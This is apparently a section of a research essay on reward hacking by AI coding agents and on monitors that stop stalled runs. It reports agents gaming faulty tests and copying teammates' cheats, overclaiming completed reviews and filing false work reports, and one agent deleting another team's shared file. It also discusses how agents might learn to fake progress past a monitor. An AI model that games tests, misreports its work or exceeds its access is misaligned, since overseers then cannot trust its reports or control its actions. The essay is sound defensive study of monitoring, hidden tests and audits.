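*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested what agents do when they can't pass honestly. Each programming problem had one visible test with a wrong expected answer, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions prohibited workarounds and told the agent to abort and explain if it could not complete the task. The study included 17 experiments and 20,111 agents, most of them running GPT-5.6 Luna.

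When Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In a later experiment, agents working alone were also told that code passing the visible tests would be labelled accepted, and 30 of 68 cheated. Among agents that worked in teams, weren't told this and had no earlier work to read, 4 of 68 cheated. Both groups had the same rule against cheating. Telling an agent that its run will continue as long as more tests pass could have a similar effect, although the study didn't test this.

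Seeing another agent's cheat had an even larger effect. When a shared record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. Rejecting the cheat reduced copying but did not prevent it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. An operator who restarts a stopped run with its old edits should therefore check whether those edits contain a cheat.

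Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, which favours cheating more than a typical task does. In most experiments, the researcher planted the first cheat.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, also shows large differences between models. One of its benchmarks measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%.

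*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports cheating rates of 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, 14.1% for Claude Opus 5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These estimates are imprecise, and the interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. In one example, an agent freed up space in a shared store by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. It sells private evaluations to AI developers, but Faisal says it pays for the public tests itself.

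These rates cover all kinds of cheating, so they don't measure how often an agent would fake progress to keep a run going. But they suggest that the choice of model matters, because a monitor tested on a model that rarely cheats may be unreliable on one that cheats in half its runs.

Agents can also respond to beliefs they acquired during training about what gets rewarded. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 model that had received no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader, the process that scores the model's work, rewards completing tasks. They trained a second copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards honesty.

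The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. With a version from late in training, the copy that had learned that the grader rewards completion broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. An earlier version was much less sensitive to beliefs about the grader, with figures of 40% and 24%. Released models receive safety training, and a promise of honesty is not a stopping rule, but the result suggests that keeping a rule out of the prompt may not be enough if later models train on documents that describe it.

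### Overstated accounts of finished work

Agents also overstate what they have done when they have no obvious incentive to. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files, for example to check a payment service before release. All the files fitted into each model's context, and the prompts did not pressure the agents to finish.

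In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread, even though reading a single distinctive line was enough for a file to count as read. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

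The problem also occurs in everyday work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with records of what the agents had done. It found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. In a separate set of claims that agents had retracted after a user challenged them, 69% overstated success. Users needed an average of 4.3 more messages to deal with such a problem.

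Admissions of failure appear to be more reliable than claims of completion. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, found that the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. A monitor can therefore give more weight to an agent's "cannot finish" than to its "nearly done". That difference might shrink if training rewarded agents for admissions, because some would then come from agents that had stopped trying.

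An agent can overstate its work without trying to avoid being stopped, either because it has misread the evidence or because training rewarded confident reports. These studies don't establish how often either explanation applies.

### The experiment that would settle the question

None of these studies trained agents under a monitor that stops stalled runs and then measured whether the agents had learned to fake progress. They show that some of the necessary conditions exist, but not how often agents would fake progress.

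A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same tasks. The monitor would stop some of one copy's runs during training, and a stopped run would earn no reward. The other copy would train without the monitor. Both would then attempt new tasks while the monitor recorded its failure scores but stopped no runs.

Suppose that, at a false-stop rate of 5%, the monitor catches 30% of failing runs from the copy trained without it but only 15% from the copy trained with it. If both copies fail equally often, the first explanation to consider is that training with the monitor has made failing runs look better without making the agent better. The researchers could repeat the test with and without a description of the stopping rule in the prompt, to see whether the agent is repeating a habit reinforced in training or responding to the description. They would also need to inspect some of the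 runs, because a change in working style can make a monitor less accurate even when the agent isn't faking progress.

A sceptic can reply that most operators don't face this risk today. Research on monitors such as FailFast and StopLoss mostly applies them to finished models that weren't trained with them. Stopping a run doesn't change such a model's weights, and an agent that never receives its failure score has little basis for adjusting to it. For most operators, an outdated threshold is probably a bigger problem than an agent that has learned to avoid triggering it.

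That reply is convincing for purchased models, but it doesn't cover agents that pass visible tests without doing the work, which they can do without being trained against a monitor. It is also weaker when an operator trains a model on its own finished runs, or chooses prompts by how rarely the rule stops their runs. Gill and colleagues propose ending training attempts early and using the predicted outcome as the reward, which would train the agent directly against a predictor.

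### Defences and what they cost

*Progress tests the agent can't see* are the most direct defence against work that only satisfies the visible tests. The operator runs them on a copy of the project at each check and doesn't show the agent the results. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. The main drawback is the work of writing them. *SpecBench* averages 59 visible and 93 hidden tests per task, so adding the hidden set more than doubles the number of tests.

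More thorough visible tests can't reliably replace hidden ones. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, but on the C compiler it rose by 25 points. Hidden tests can also lose their value if a developer uses their results as a training reward, because training can then fit the agent to tests it has never seen. The final verifier should therefore use different tests from the ones that guide stopping.

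*Outcome-based monitors* learn from the verifier's results instead of from signs of progress that someone has chosen. If frequent editing no longer predicts success, retraining the monitor on recent runs reduces the weight it gives to editing. After each major change to the agent, retraining requires newly finished runs.

The failure score should also stay out of the agent's training reward, because research that Vaid cites found that including a monitor in the reward can lead a model to conceal cheating. Training attempts would then run to their normal end, which gives up savings such as the 47.5% of compute in the simulation by Gill and colleagues.

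Dropping stopped runs from the training data doesn't avoid the problem, because the remaining runs are still disproportionately the kind the monitor allows to continue. In the example of quiet and busy runs, letting some runs continue at random and weighting the successes, as described earlier, would restore the original mix on average.

*Random audits* can reveal faked progress that no automatic signal detects. If faked progress occurs in 5% of runs, a random sample of 59 runs has a 95% chance of including at least one case. At ten minutes per run and $60 an hour, reviewing that sample costs $590. If it occurs in only 1% of runs, the same chance requires 299 reviews, which cost almost $3,000.

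A language model can do some of this work. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the agent's logs. It scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports, about 13 points more than the same model scored when simply asked to look for unfaithful claims. Detectors can still miss cases. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to find cheating in its evaluations and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds.

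Audits deter an agent only if they affect its training. In the earlier example, looking busy raised the expected reward by 0.04. If the developer audits 5% of runs and the audits always catch faked progress, the penalty has to exceed 0.8 to outweigh that gain. A penalty this large would also do considerable harm when an auditor wrongly accuses an honest agent.

Audits are useful even without penalties because they show whether a progress signal still predicts success. Suppose an operator audits 100 randomly chosen runs that passed 18 of 20 visible tests and finds that 80 succeeded. After an update, only 60 of 100 such runs succeeded. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large drop, so the operator should stop relying on that signal until someone has inspected the runs and found the cause.

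*Hiding the failure score and threshold*, as clinical trials hide their interim results, makes it harder for an agent to adjust its behaviour to the stopping rule. This is easy to set up, but it also prevents the agent from using the information for good purposes, such as asking for help when its score is poor. An operator can't hide every progress signal, because the agent needs most of its test results to do the work. Hiding the score during runs also doesn't prevent training from reinforcing habits that lead to better scores from the monitor. The operator can still tell the agent how much time remains before a fixed cap.
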